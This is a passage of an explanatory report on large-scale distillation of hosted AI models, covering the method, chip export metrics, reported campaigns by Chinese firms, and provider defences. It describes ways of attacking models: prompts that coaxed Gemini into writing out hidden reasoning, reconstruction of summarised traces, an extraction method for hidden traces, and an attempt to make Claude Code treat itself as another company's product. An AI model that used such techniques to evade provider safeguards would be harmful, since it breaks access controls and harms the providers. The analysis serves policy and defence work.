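# Chip export controls, access restrictions and provider duties as levers against large-scale model distillation

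## Distillation, hosted models and AI chips

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models, mostly to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large, expensive one. They can also distill someone else's model if they can query it and keep the answers. In a joint cybersecurity advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models through millions of requests, in breach of the terms of use. Governments and AI companies have three main levers against distillation on that scale: export controls on AI chips, restrictions on who may use a model, and duties on the companies that supply models and computing.

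### Copying a teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The best results came from very large networks, or from averaging many networks together, but both required too much computation to run for large numbers of users. Hinton and his colleagues wanted to transfer what the large model had learned to a small one.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" starts from the fact that an image classifier produces a probability for every label it knows. Shown a picture of a BMW, it gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The correct label alone doesn't include this information. A student model trained to reproduce all the probabilities learns which things resemble each other, and therefore much about how the classifier, its teacher, will label new pictures.

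The trouble is that the informative probabilities are tiny, so a student loses almost nothing by ignoring them. Hinton and colleagues got round this with a setting called temperature. A network first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each label $i$ and then turns the scores into probabilities $q_i$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Suppose the scores are 10 for BMW, 4 for garbage truck and 0 for carrot. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At $T=5$ they are 70%, 21% and 9%, so a student can now learn from the ranking of the wrong answers. The student trains at the high temperature and returns to 1 afterwards.

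On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained alone made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. In a variant of this experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6% of them after the researchers corrected a single bias term. They tuned that correction on the test itself, which inflates the second figure. The smaller network had learned the shape of a 3 from the small probabilities that the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

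Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, whereas people tend to identify it with the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can supply inputs and record outputs can sample this mapping without access to the weights.

A chatbot works in a similar way to the classifier. At each step it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A student could train on those probabilities too, but companies that sell access to a model usually return only the text. The meaning of "distillation" has therefore broadened. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes how it came to include training on pairs of prompts and outputs, on reasoning traces (the intermediate steps a model writes before its final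 answer), and on a stronger model's verdicts as a judge. A distiller may now use the teacher to write answers for the student to imitate, write tasks for the student to practise on, or grade the student's attempts. *A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) classifies the methods more finely, separating labelling, expanding and curating data, but most of its classes need only text from the teacher.

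### Hosted models, open-weight models and stolen ones

How much a distiller can see of a teacher model depends on how its owner distributes it. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, runs on its provider's computers. Programs send it requests and receive answers through an interface called an API, and the provider keeps the weights private. The owner of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Anyone with the hardware can then run the model privately, read its probabilities at every step, and inspect its internal activations, while the owner has no account to close or request log to search.

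Both open and closed models serve as teachers in ordinary work. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's Nemotron models derive in large part from Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo from a mix of open and closed ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, separates authorised from adversarial distillation by permission. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive open licence. Authorised distillation may use the teacher's probabilities and hidden states, while the adversarial kind usually has only the outputs.

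Distillation also differs from the theft of weights, though public debate often confuses the two. A thief who copies the parameter file from a company's servers has the model itself, including abilities nobody has thought to test, and can run it without any training. A distiller trains a different model, which has its own weights and resembles the teacher to the extent that the training examples covered the teacher's abilities. Sokhansanj describes the teacher as a black box throughout this process. Better server security would stop the thief but not the distiller, who needs only the outputs the company sends to its customers.

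### The stages of training, and why each needs chips

Developers build a language model in stages, and the teacher's help comes mostly in the later ones.

The first is pretraining. The model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the parameters after every batch to improve the predictions. A common rule of thumb is that this takes six operations (multiplications and additions) per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. One H100, the NVIDIA chip behind many recent models, would need about 190 years to do this at its theoretical top speed, so developers spread the work over clusters of thousands of chips. By June 2025 the Colossus fleet of the US developer xAI held 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the related H200s and 30,000 newer chips, according to IFP's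 *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from a US think tank. Distillation does not remove the need for pretraining, because a distiller normally starts from a pretrained model, either its own or a published one.

The second stage is fine-tuning on examples, where each exchange (a request and its answer) becomes one piece of training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reproduces the kind of prompt the company received in bulk, which gives the model the role of an expert data analyst and asks for "complete and transparent reasoning". Suppose such a prompt also says that a shop had 2,000 orders averaging $50 in February and 1,900 averaging $40 in March, and asks why revenue fell. The model answers that revenue dropped 24%, from $100,000 to $76,000, because the number of orders fell by 5% and the average order by 20%. It adds that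 the shop should first find out why customers are buying less each time. The distiller's program saves the request, the answer and any visible reasoning as one record. The Frontier Model Forum describes datasets made up of these triplets.

In training, the student receives the request $x$ and has to predict the saved answer, token by token. The quantity to bring down is

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

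where $y_t$ is the token the teacher wrote at position $t$ and $p$ is the probability the student gave it. If the student put only a 10% chance on "20" where the teacher wrote "20%", that token adds 2.3 to the loss; at 50% it would add 0.7. One record barely moves the model. Tens of thousands of variations, with other shops and other puzzles, move it towards the teacher's way of breaking a problem down. Each saved token is also a single choice, where Hinton's student had the whole list of probabilities to learn from, which is one reason distillers of hosted models want so many exchanges.

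Fine-tuning a model on reasoning traces can improve it far more than fine-tuning on answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on school arithmetic problems. The model reached 3.43% accuracy when trained on questions and bare answers, and between 52% and 55% when trained with reasoning traces from commercial models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. On harder competition mathematics, the gain shrank to between one and five percentage points.

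Fine-tuning needs chips for the same reason as pretraining, but far fewer of them. Anthropic attributes a total of about 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (an assumption, since Anthropic gives no average), they would total 32 billion tokens, and training on them once would take about 1/300 of the computing in the pretraining example above. The answers were also generated on the provider's chips.

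Reinforcement learning comes after that. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, since the model has to write each one in full before it can learn from it. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), researchers trained a model of 4 billion parameters on mathematics for 234 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. Even this laboratory-scale run, on eight GPUs, produced nearly 240,000 attempts of up to 3,072 tokens each. Running a model, which engineers call inference, used to happen after training. IFP's *The H20 Problem* argues that it has become central to training itself.

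A teacher model can supply the tasks for reinforcement learning and score the student's answers. Anthropic describes distillers who wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for this purpose. In one of the reported campaigns, distillers prompted Claude to grade answers against a rubric, making it the student's reward model, the component that rates its attempts. Grades from a language model are not always sound. *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (2025) notes that a teacher is an unreliable judge of its own outputs when simply asked, so it trains a separate reward model on comparisons between teacher and student responses.

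A more exact kind of grading scores each token of the student's attempt by the probability the teacher would have given it. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter student on 1,110 demonstrations from a stronger model, then trained it further by having that model grade the student's own attempts in this way. The second step raised the average score by 0.84 (95% confidence interval −0.76 to +2.54), so it may have added nothing. The technique also requires the teacher's probabilities, which are available from an open-weight model but not from a hosted model that returns only text.

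### Measuring a chip

A rule about chips needs some number for how powerful a chip is. The US rules use total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes them, gives the definition in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

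MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets count each step as two operations, so one can multiply the datasheet's trillions of operations per second directly by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each input number. Chips process short, less precise numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that if a chip handles several bit lengths, one calculates the product for each and uses the highest.

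NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros, but BIS counts performance without it. According to a footnote in an older datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), the figure without sparsity is half as large.

$$\text{TPP} = \frac{1{,}979}{2} \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$$

The 8-bit figure, 3,958, leads to the same result. An H100's TPP is more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800. IFP puts the ratio at almost ten, which fits a second threshold of 1,600 for chips that pack a lot of processing into a small area. TPP also adds up across chips. The remote access rule that BIS (2026) issued in November applies above 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

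TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data. IFP notes that processing power usually limits the speed of training, while memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of inference. The H20, which NVIDIA designed to fit under the export thresholds, has about a sixth of the H200's processing power, but IFP found it 20% faster than an H100 at inference. A limit on TPP therefore restricts pretraining most and may restrict reinforcement learning less, because much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts.

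### Where each lever acts

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the quality of a distilled model depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can get and how much computing power is available to train on them. Export controls limit that computing power by making the chips for pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning scarcer or more expensive. Access restrictions limit who may send requests to a model, from where and how often. Anthropic, for instance, sells no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Provider duties require the cloud platforms, resellers and data-centre operators that pass on requests or rent out chips to find out who their customers are. None of these measures can make an output unreadable once the distiller has saved it.

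## The distillation campaigns reported since 2024, and where ordinary use ends

DeepSeek was the first Chinese company publicly accused of large-scale distillation. In 2024 security researchers at Microsoft saw people with alleged ties to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data out through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026 three US developers disclosed what they had found on their own services.

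### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February. In the passages The News quotes, the company said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees getting round its access restrictions through third-party routers, services that pass requests on and hide where they came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1 came out, and that it now described "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences.

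*GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which Google Threat Intelligence Group published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Google normally shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. These prompts told the model to write its "thinking content" in the user's language, apparently to get the full text. Because the questions ranged so widely, Google suspected an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google noticed the campaign while it was under way and reports that it protected the reasoning traces.

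Google's February report named no company and attributed the distillation attempts to private firms and researchers all over the world. Later accounts have tended to omit this, and two contradict the report. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, writes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all blamed Chinese companies in February, and Yusuf Mahmood told the House committee in written testimony that Google and xAI had accused Chinese companies.

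Anthropic's disclosure of 23 February was much more specific. The company attributed 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for almost 80% of them, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1%.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to the two senators who lead the Senate Banking Committee. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US think tank SCSP, presents this disclosure alongside the earlier one, and the two total about 45 million exchanges.

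| Accused company | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading against rubrics, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | over 3.4 million | multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | over 13 million | coding by autonomous agents, use of tools |
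| Alibaba | June 2026 | over 28.8 million | multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days. Across 25,000 accounts, that is about 26 a day for each, which a programmer using a coding assistant can easily reach in a morning. If the exchanges were spread roughly evenly, most of the accounts would have looked ordinary on their own.

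### How a provider attributes the traffic

Anthropic therefore had to work out which accounts belonged together. A provider can see each request's network address, time and some traces of the software that sent it, as well as each account's payment method. On the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek, Anthropic found identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It interpreted this as load balancing, in which an operator spreads requests over many accounts so that more get through and no account stands out.

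Clues of this kind show that one operator controls many accounts, but not who the operator is. Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company by linking it to information outside its own systems. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the company. Request metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of the MiniMax traffic fitted that company's public product roadmap. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms confirmed part of this.

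Anthropic also had to infer what the requests were for, because the prompts didn't state that the answers would become training data. It looked for high volume in a few narrow areas, repetitive wording, and content that a developer would want for training. Some of the prompts are hard to explain except as a way to collect training data, such as DeepSeek's requests that Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Other signs are weaker. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, but many legitimate customers also switch to a new model on its first day.

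Anthropic had "high confidence" in its attributions. It described the kinds of evidence it used but didn't publish the logs, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. SCSP calls the counts provider allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February disclosure to argue for the chip export controls it already supported.

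The counts could be wrong in either direction. Many distillers reach Claude through resellers, and one reseller network Anthropic found was running more than 20,000 accounts and mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Uren describes the resellers' customers as professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Anthropic's counts are too high if it mistook some ordinary customers' requests for distillation, and too low if some distillers escaped notice or bought saved answers from a reseller and never sent a request themselves.

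I would separate the existence of the campaigns from their size.

OpenAI and Anthropic, each observing its own systems, reported similar conduct by DeepSeek. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Helen Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models. Anthropic is the only source for the exact totals.

### The government's list and its dates

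Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned of distillation campaigns that let foreign actors release models which appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory on 8 September. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the US government's most detailed public account so far.

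The NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies in Anthropic's February disclosure, and said that all six had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness. They also listed the models each company had distilled. MiniMax, for example, had used several Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2 model in late 2025, and had tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The agencies listed models and abilities for DeepSeek and Moonshot, but did not give a number of exchanges.

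The agencies' list of models that DeepSeek distilled can't be right as it stands. They say DeepSeek distilled twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. Of the twelve, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time to help train the original versions.

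The agencies may have meant later revisions, since DeepSeek kept both names when it released an updated R1 in May 2025 and V3.2 in December. If they meant V3.2, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 could have contributed to it, and only the end of the stated period would be wrong. But most of the list would then have no bearing on the R1 that caused alarm in Washington in January 2025. The error makes the advisory poor evidence of how DeepSeek built any particular model, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek, because OpenAI and Anthropic made their own observations.

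OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, saying that Moonshot had used wide-scale distillation to improve its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### The Chinese replies

The accused companies have said very little. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, and neither did Alibaba in June. Shopifreaks' *Alibaba bans employees from using Anthropic’s Claude Code as of July 10* (2026) reported that Alibaba had not publicly addressed the accusation by 8 July, though it had told employees to stop using Claude Code from 10 July, citing security risks. After the September advisory, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

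The most specific rebuttal came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, on the social network X. Xian pointed out that Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) also quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

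Xian's argument works well against the idea that Moonshot made K3 out of Fable 5, but it is weaker against the agencies' actual claim, that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data in training K3. Fine-tuning takes much less time than pretraining, so a developer with a nearly finished model could add new examples within two weeks. The window may also have been longer than 15 days. Uren reports that on 30 June Anthropic announced it would restore access to Fable 5 after the US government lifted temporary export controls on it, which implies that customers had been using it before the controls. None of this is evidence that Moonshot used Fable 5, and the agencies did not publish any.

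China's government has replied at greater length. On 27 July, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing and amounted to a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). After the September advisory, a ministry spokesperson defended the technique more explicitly, calling distillation a neutral method in common use around the world and saying China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) report these remarks in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, written for the state newspaper Global Times, and add that the agencies had provided no evidence.

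The ministry is right that distillation is common. Its American accusers agree, and Google sells tools for it. But the accusers object to fake accounts, disguised origins and broken terms of use, and the ministry doesn't address those objections by defending the technique. The charge of a double standard doesn't address them either. American developers do build on Chinese models, as Nvidia did with Nemotron, but the models Lambert had in mind are open-weight, so their owners meant others to use them.

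### Four hard cases

Fortune (2026) described the February dispute as part of a debate over where fraud ends and standard practice begins. Four cases show how hard it is to tell the two apart.

A shop might pay for a hosted model to sort 50,000 customer emails into complaints, orders and questions, then train its own small model on the answers to do the sorting more cheaply. This is distillation, and hardly anyone objects to it. Toner writes that people largely accept academic distillation of commercial models too, as long as the researchers aren't building something that competes with the original model's owner. So whether a use is acceptable can depend on what the customer does with the answers months later, but the provider sees only the request, which may be identical in both cases.

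Suppose an American chatbot company does the same through a paid account in its own name, to improve a product that competes with the teacher model. The company has not hidden its identity, but according to Toner, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treated the reported campaigns as breaches of contract because their goal was to train competing models. That reasoning applies equally to an American rival. The Chinese complaint about double standards has some merit here, because the US agencies wrote only about China-based companies, while Google had found distillers all over the world.

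Nationality affects what the terms allow. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Chinese companies, so an engineer at a Chinese company who uses Claude to fix a spreadsheet breaches the terms without distilling anything. Nationality also explains much of Washington's interest, because agencies and companies also worry about what the Chinese military might do with a stronger model. But a developer's nationality is not evidence of whether it has trained on another model's outputs.

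A lab can also train on conversations that other people have collected. Users post their chatbot exchanges on websites, and a lab that gathers web text for pretraining will pick some of them up. Its model then learns from another model's outputs, although the lab has sent no requests, opened no accounts and agreed to no terms. Uren describes a more troubling version, in which resellers in China save their customers' requests and the answers, then sell these logs to model makers. The reseller has deceived the provider, and the customers wrote their prompts for their own purposes. The lab has only bought a dataset, possibly knowing exactly where it came from, but it gets much the same training data as if it had run the accounts itself.

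The easiest of the four is the distillation of an open-weight model whose licence allows it. Yet among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled, the agencies' advisory lists GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use and modification. The agencies don't explain why this model belongs in a list of malicious extraction.

The number of requests is a poor way to distinguish distillation campaigns from ordinary use. A large company may legitimately send a hosted model millions of requests a month, while the DeepSeek campaign in Anthropic's disclosure came to 150,000. The amount of data affects how much a student model can learn, but not whether its developer was entitled to the data.

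Deception is more useful as a warning sign of a distillation campaign than as a way to define one. Thousands of accounts under false names are good evidence that whoever runs them expects the provider to refuse. But ordinary people in China also use false identities to reach Claude, because they have no permitted way to use it, and the American rival in the example above distils under its own name.

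The remaining criterion is permission, which the Frontier Model Forum and SCSP both use. It sorts most of the cases sensibly, since the shop and the user of GPT-oss have permission and the American rival and the operators of the fake accounts do not. But each provider writes its own terms, so a company could turn the shop into an offender by forbidding all training on its outputs. Permission is also hard to apply to published transcripts, where the lab has no contract with the provider.

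Just Security, which argues for sanctions on the Chinese companies, takes up the objection that US labs scraped the web for their own training data and may often have committed violations in the process. If the wrong is taking material without permission, website owners and authors have the same kind of grievance against US labs. One can still argue that fraud with tens of thousands of accounts is worse than scraping a public page, but that argument relies on the deception, since both involve taking something without asking.

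Permission is therefore the most useful test of whether distillation is adversarial. Deception is evidence that permission was missing, and scale shows how much the case matters. Permission does not change an answer's value as training data, which is the same whether the shop paid for the answer or obtained it through a fake account.

### A running example

The costs of distillation are easier to compare with one example in mind. MiniMax's alleged campaign provides the number of exchanges, 13 million. Anthropic gave no average length, so the example assumes 3,000 output tokens per exchange:

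$$13 \times 10^6 \times 3{,}000 = 3.9 \times 10^{10}$$

That is 39 billion tokens of teacher output. The assumed length is longer than the 2,000 tokens used earlier for all three campaigns because MiniMax's prompts were mostly about coding and tool use, where an answer may contain a whole program file. The true average could easily be a third as long or three times as long, so the total could be anywhere between 13 and 117 billion tokens. The agencies' phrase, billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, fits any total in that range.

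The student in the example has 32 billion active parameters, the figure Moonshot published for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters in total. Many large models consist of specialised sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token. The active parameters are those used for that token, and they largely determine how much computing it requires. MiniMax's own M2 is smaller, with about 10 billion active parameters, so the example combines one company's alleged campaign with another's model and doesn't reconstruct what either company did.

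## Why observable outputs can be used for training, and what providers can hide

The 39 billion tokens in the running example are ordinary output, which a provider sends to any customer it accepts. Four claims imply that a provider can't sell such output and also stop people from training on it.

A provider has to show customers its model's answers, because that is what they pay for. The answers carry information about the ability that produced them, so a reader can learn something about proving from a worked proof. A single request rarely reveals what the customer will do with the answer. Customers can also keep answers, pool them with others and pass them on. Providers can counter each of these by showing less, degrading what they show, looking for suspicious patterns or watermarking their text. These measures can limit or degrade what a student model learns. But if these four claims hold,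 no provider can make an answer both fully useful to the customer and useless as training data.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that nobody can enforce a ban on distillation by technical means, since anyone with access to a model's output can rearrange it into training data. This applies to honest customers as well as fraudulent ones.

### Learning from samples

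Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ the student's probability for the same answer. (In the earlier formula for a single record, $p$ stood for the student.) Training tries to minimise the average of $-\log q$ over answers that come from the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[-\log q(y \mid x)\big]$$

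One can split this average into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x)) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and the student can't change it. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when the two match. The student with the lowest possible loss therefore behaves exactly like the teacher on these requests.

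A distiller can't average over every answer the teacher might give, but $N$ saved exchanges are enough for an estimate:

$$\mathcal{L}(q) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The formula no longer contains the teacher's probabilities, but they still affect the result because likely answers appear in the data more often than unlikely ones. Samples are therefore enough for training.

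Full probabilities give the student more information per query, though. Suppose that in the answer about the shop's revenue, the teacher would write "20%" with a probability of 70% and "a fifth" with a probability of 30%. One saved answer contains only one of the two. A distiller who repeated the request 100 times could estimate the 70% to within about five percentage points, while a single reply that listed the probabilities would give it exactly. For a token with a probability of 0.25%, the distiller would need 400 requests on average to see it once. In practice, distillers send many different requests instead of repeating the same request hundreds of times, and the student learns what the answers have in common.

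*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) measures this surplus as the mutual information $I(X;Z \mid Y)$, where $X$ is the input, $Y$ the correct next token and $Z$ the teacher's raw scores. This is the information the scores contain about the input beyond what the correct token provides. The proposed defence passes the scores through a matrix before release to remove some of this information. The defence is relevant only to providers that release scores.

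These formulas describe the best possible student, and a real training run may fall far short of it, so they do not prove that a student will succeed. Seeing a system's outputs is not always enough to learn the system. For example, cryptographers design functions whose next output, as far as anyone knows, cannot be predicted even from millions of earlier ones. Language models differ from such functions because their answers consist of words and steps that a pretrained student has already largely learned. Experiments are needed to determine how well students learn from those answers.

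### Withholding probabilities and reasoning

Many APIs used to return token probabilities along with the text. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues write that many providers have since restricted these probabilities because of the risk of extraction. They cite *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini and colleagues recovered some of a hosted model's weights through queries alone, without training a student.

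Honest customers lost a useful signal when providers withheld token probabilities. The shop that sorts its emails with a hosted model could have used them to pass doubtful cases to an employee. Distillers lost the richest signal per query but could still collect the text. Sokhansanj, writing in July 2026, saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining token probabilities or full hidden reasoning. If that is right, whatever student models learned in the reported campaigns came from the kind of output any customer could get.

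Providers can also hide the reasoning trace. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. This makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached its answer, but a summary is less likely to repeat a password or other secret from the full trace. Leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic also summarises what the model writes between tool calls. According to Libon and colleagues, the same leak exposed a second measure, which adds fake tool definitions to the model's instructions.

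Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether showing only summaries protects a model's reasoning from distillation. They first used an open-weight 14-billion-parameter teacher, so that they could compare summaries with the full traces. A second model summarised each trace, and a third, weak model expanded the summary into a plausible chain of reasoning, which didn't have to match the original as long as a student could learn from it. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on either the reconstructions or the originals. The student trained on reconstructions did worse straight after distillation, but after a further round of reinforcement learning there was essentially no gap on the harder mathematics problems.

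They repeated the test with summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They also had the full hidden traces for the Claude and GPT models, obtained with an extraction method they had disclosed to the companies. Google had already blocked that method. Reconstructed and full traces again led to similar results after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning makes such a difference because it can improve a student model that just occasionally succeeds, so the distilled data needs only to get the student to that point. In the same study, distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve when given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made correct solutions more frequent. Earlier tests of defences missed this effect because they stopped right after distillation.

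The student models had at most 3 billion parameters and the tasks were all mathematical, so the result may not carry over to a frontier developer's coding agent. Still, Anthropic has reported a similar approach in practice. It says that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces in a later phase of its campaign.

### Altering answers so that they train badly

A provider can also leave its text visible but make it less useful for training other models. In February, Anthropic was developing safeguards meant to do this without making the product worse for legitimate customers. The US agencies' September advisory also recommends altering answers.

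Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, worked out the best-known method. The provider doesn't know what student the distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. Before the teacher writes a token, the method estimates for each candidate $v$ how much worse the proxy would become at a set of test problems if it trained on that token:

$$\Delta(v) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(v)\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

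Here $\theta$ stands for the proxy's parameters, $q_\theta(v)$ for the probability it gives the token, $\eta$ for the size of the training step and $\ell$ for its loss on the problems. The teacher then chooses its next token with probabilities

$$\Pr(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. A token for which $\lambda\Delta$ is 0.7 becomes twice as likely relative to one for which it is zero. The teacher therefore leans towards tokens that it finds plausible itself but that would harm a student.

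Calculating $\Delta$ directly would take a training step and a full round of testing for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. Savani and colleagues instead copy the proxy and nudge the copy's parameters once, in the direction that makes it worse at the problems. The tokens to which this copy assigns a higher probability than the original does are approximately the harmful ones, so the teacher needs only two runs of the proxy per position, one with the original and one with the copy.

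In the first test, on school arithmetic, the method let the teacher keep 70% accuracy while a student trained on its traces ended up worse than before distillation. Making the teacher's output more random had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

But a drop to 70% accuracy is a heavy loss for a model that otherwise gets 87% of these problems right, and the text gets worse too. In a published example from a teacher at 71% accuracy, the answer to a problem about a painter's sales opens with the word "fiber" repeated several times, followed by a statement that the model isn't designed to help with sales calculations and then a correct solution. At 82% accuracy, the example reads almost normally, apart from a stray "Stingy Betty" near the end. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switch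 to another language even though the question was in English.

Distillers can also work around milder settings. The student in the first test trained on every trace equally. *The Distillation Game* compared it with an adaptive student, which gives more weight to the traces that help it most on other problems. It also tested a cheaper defence called Product-of-Experts, which blends the teacher's predictions with those of a weaker proxy. On school arithmetic, the results were:

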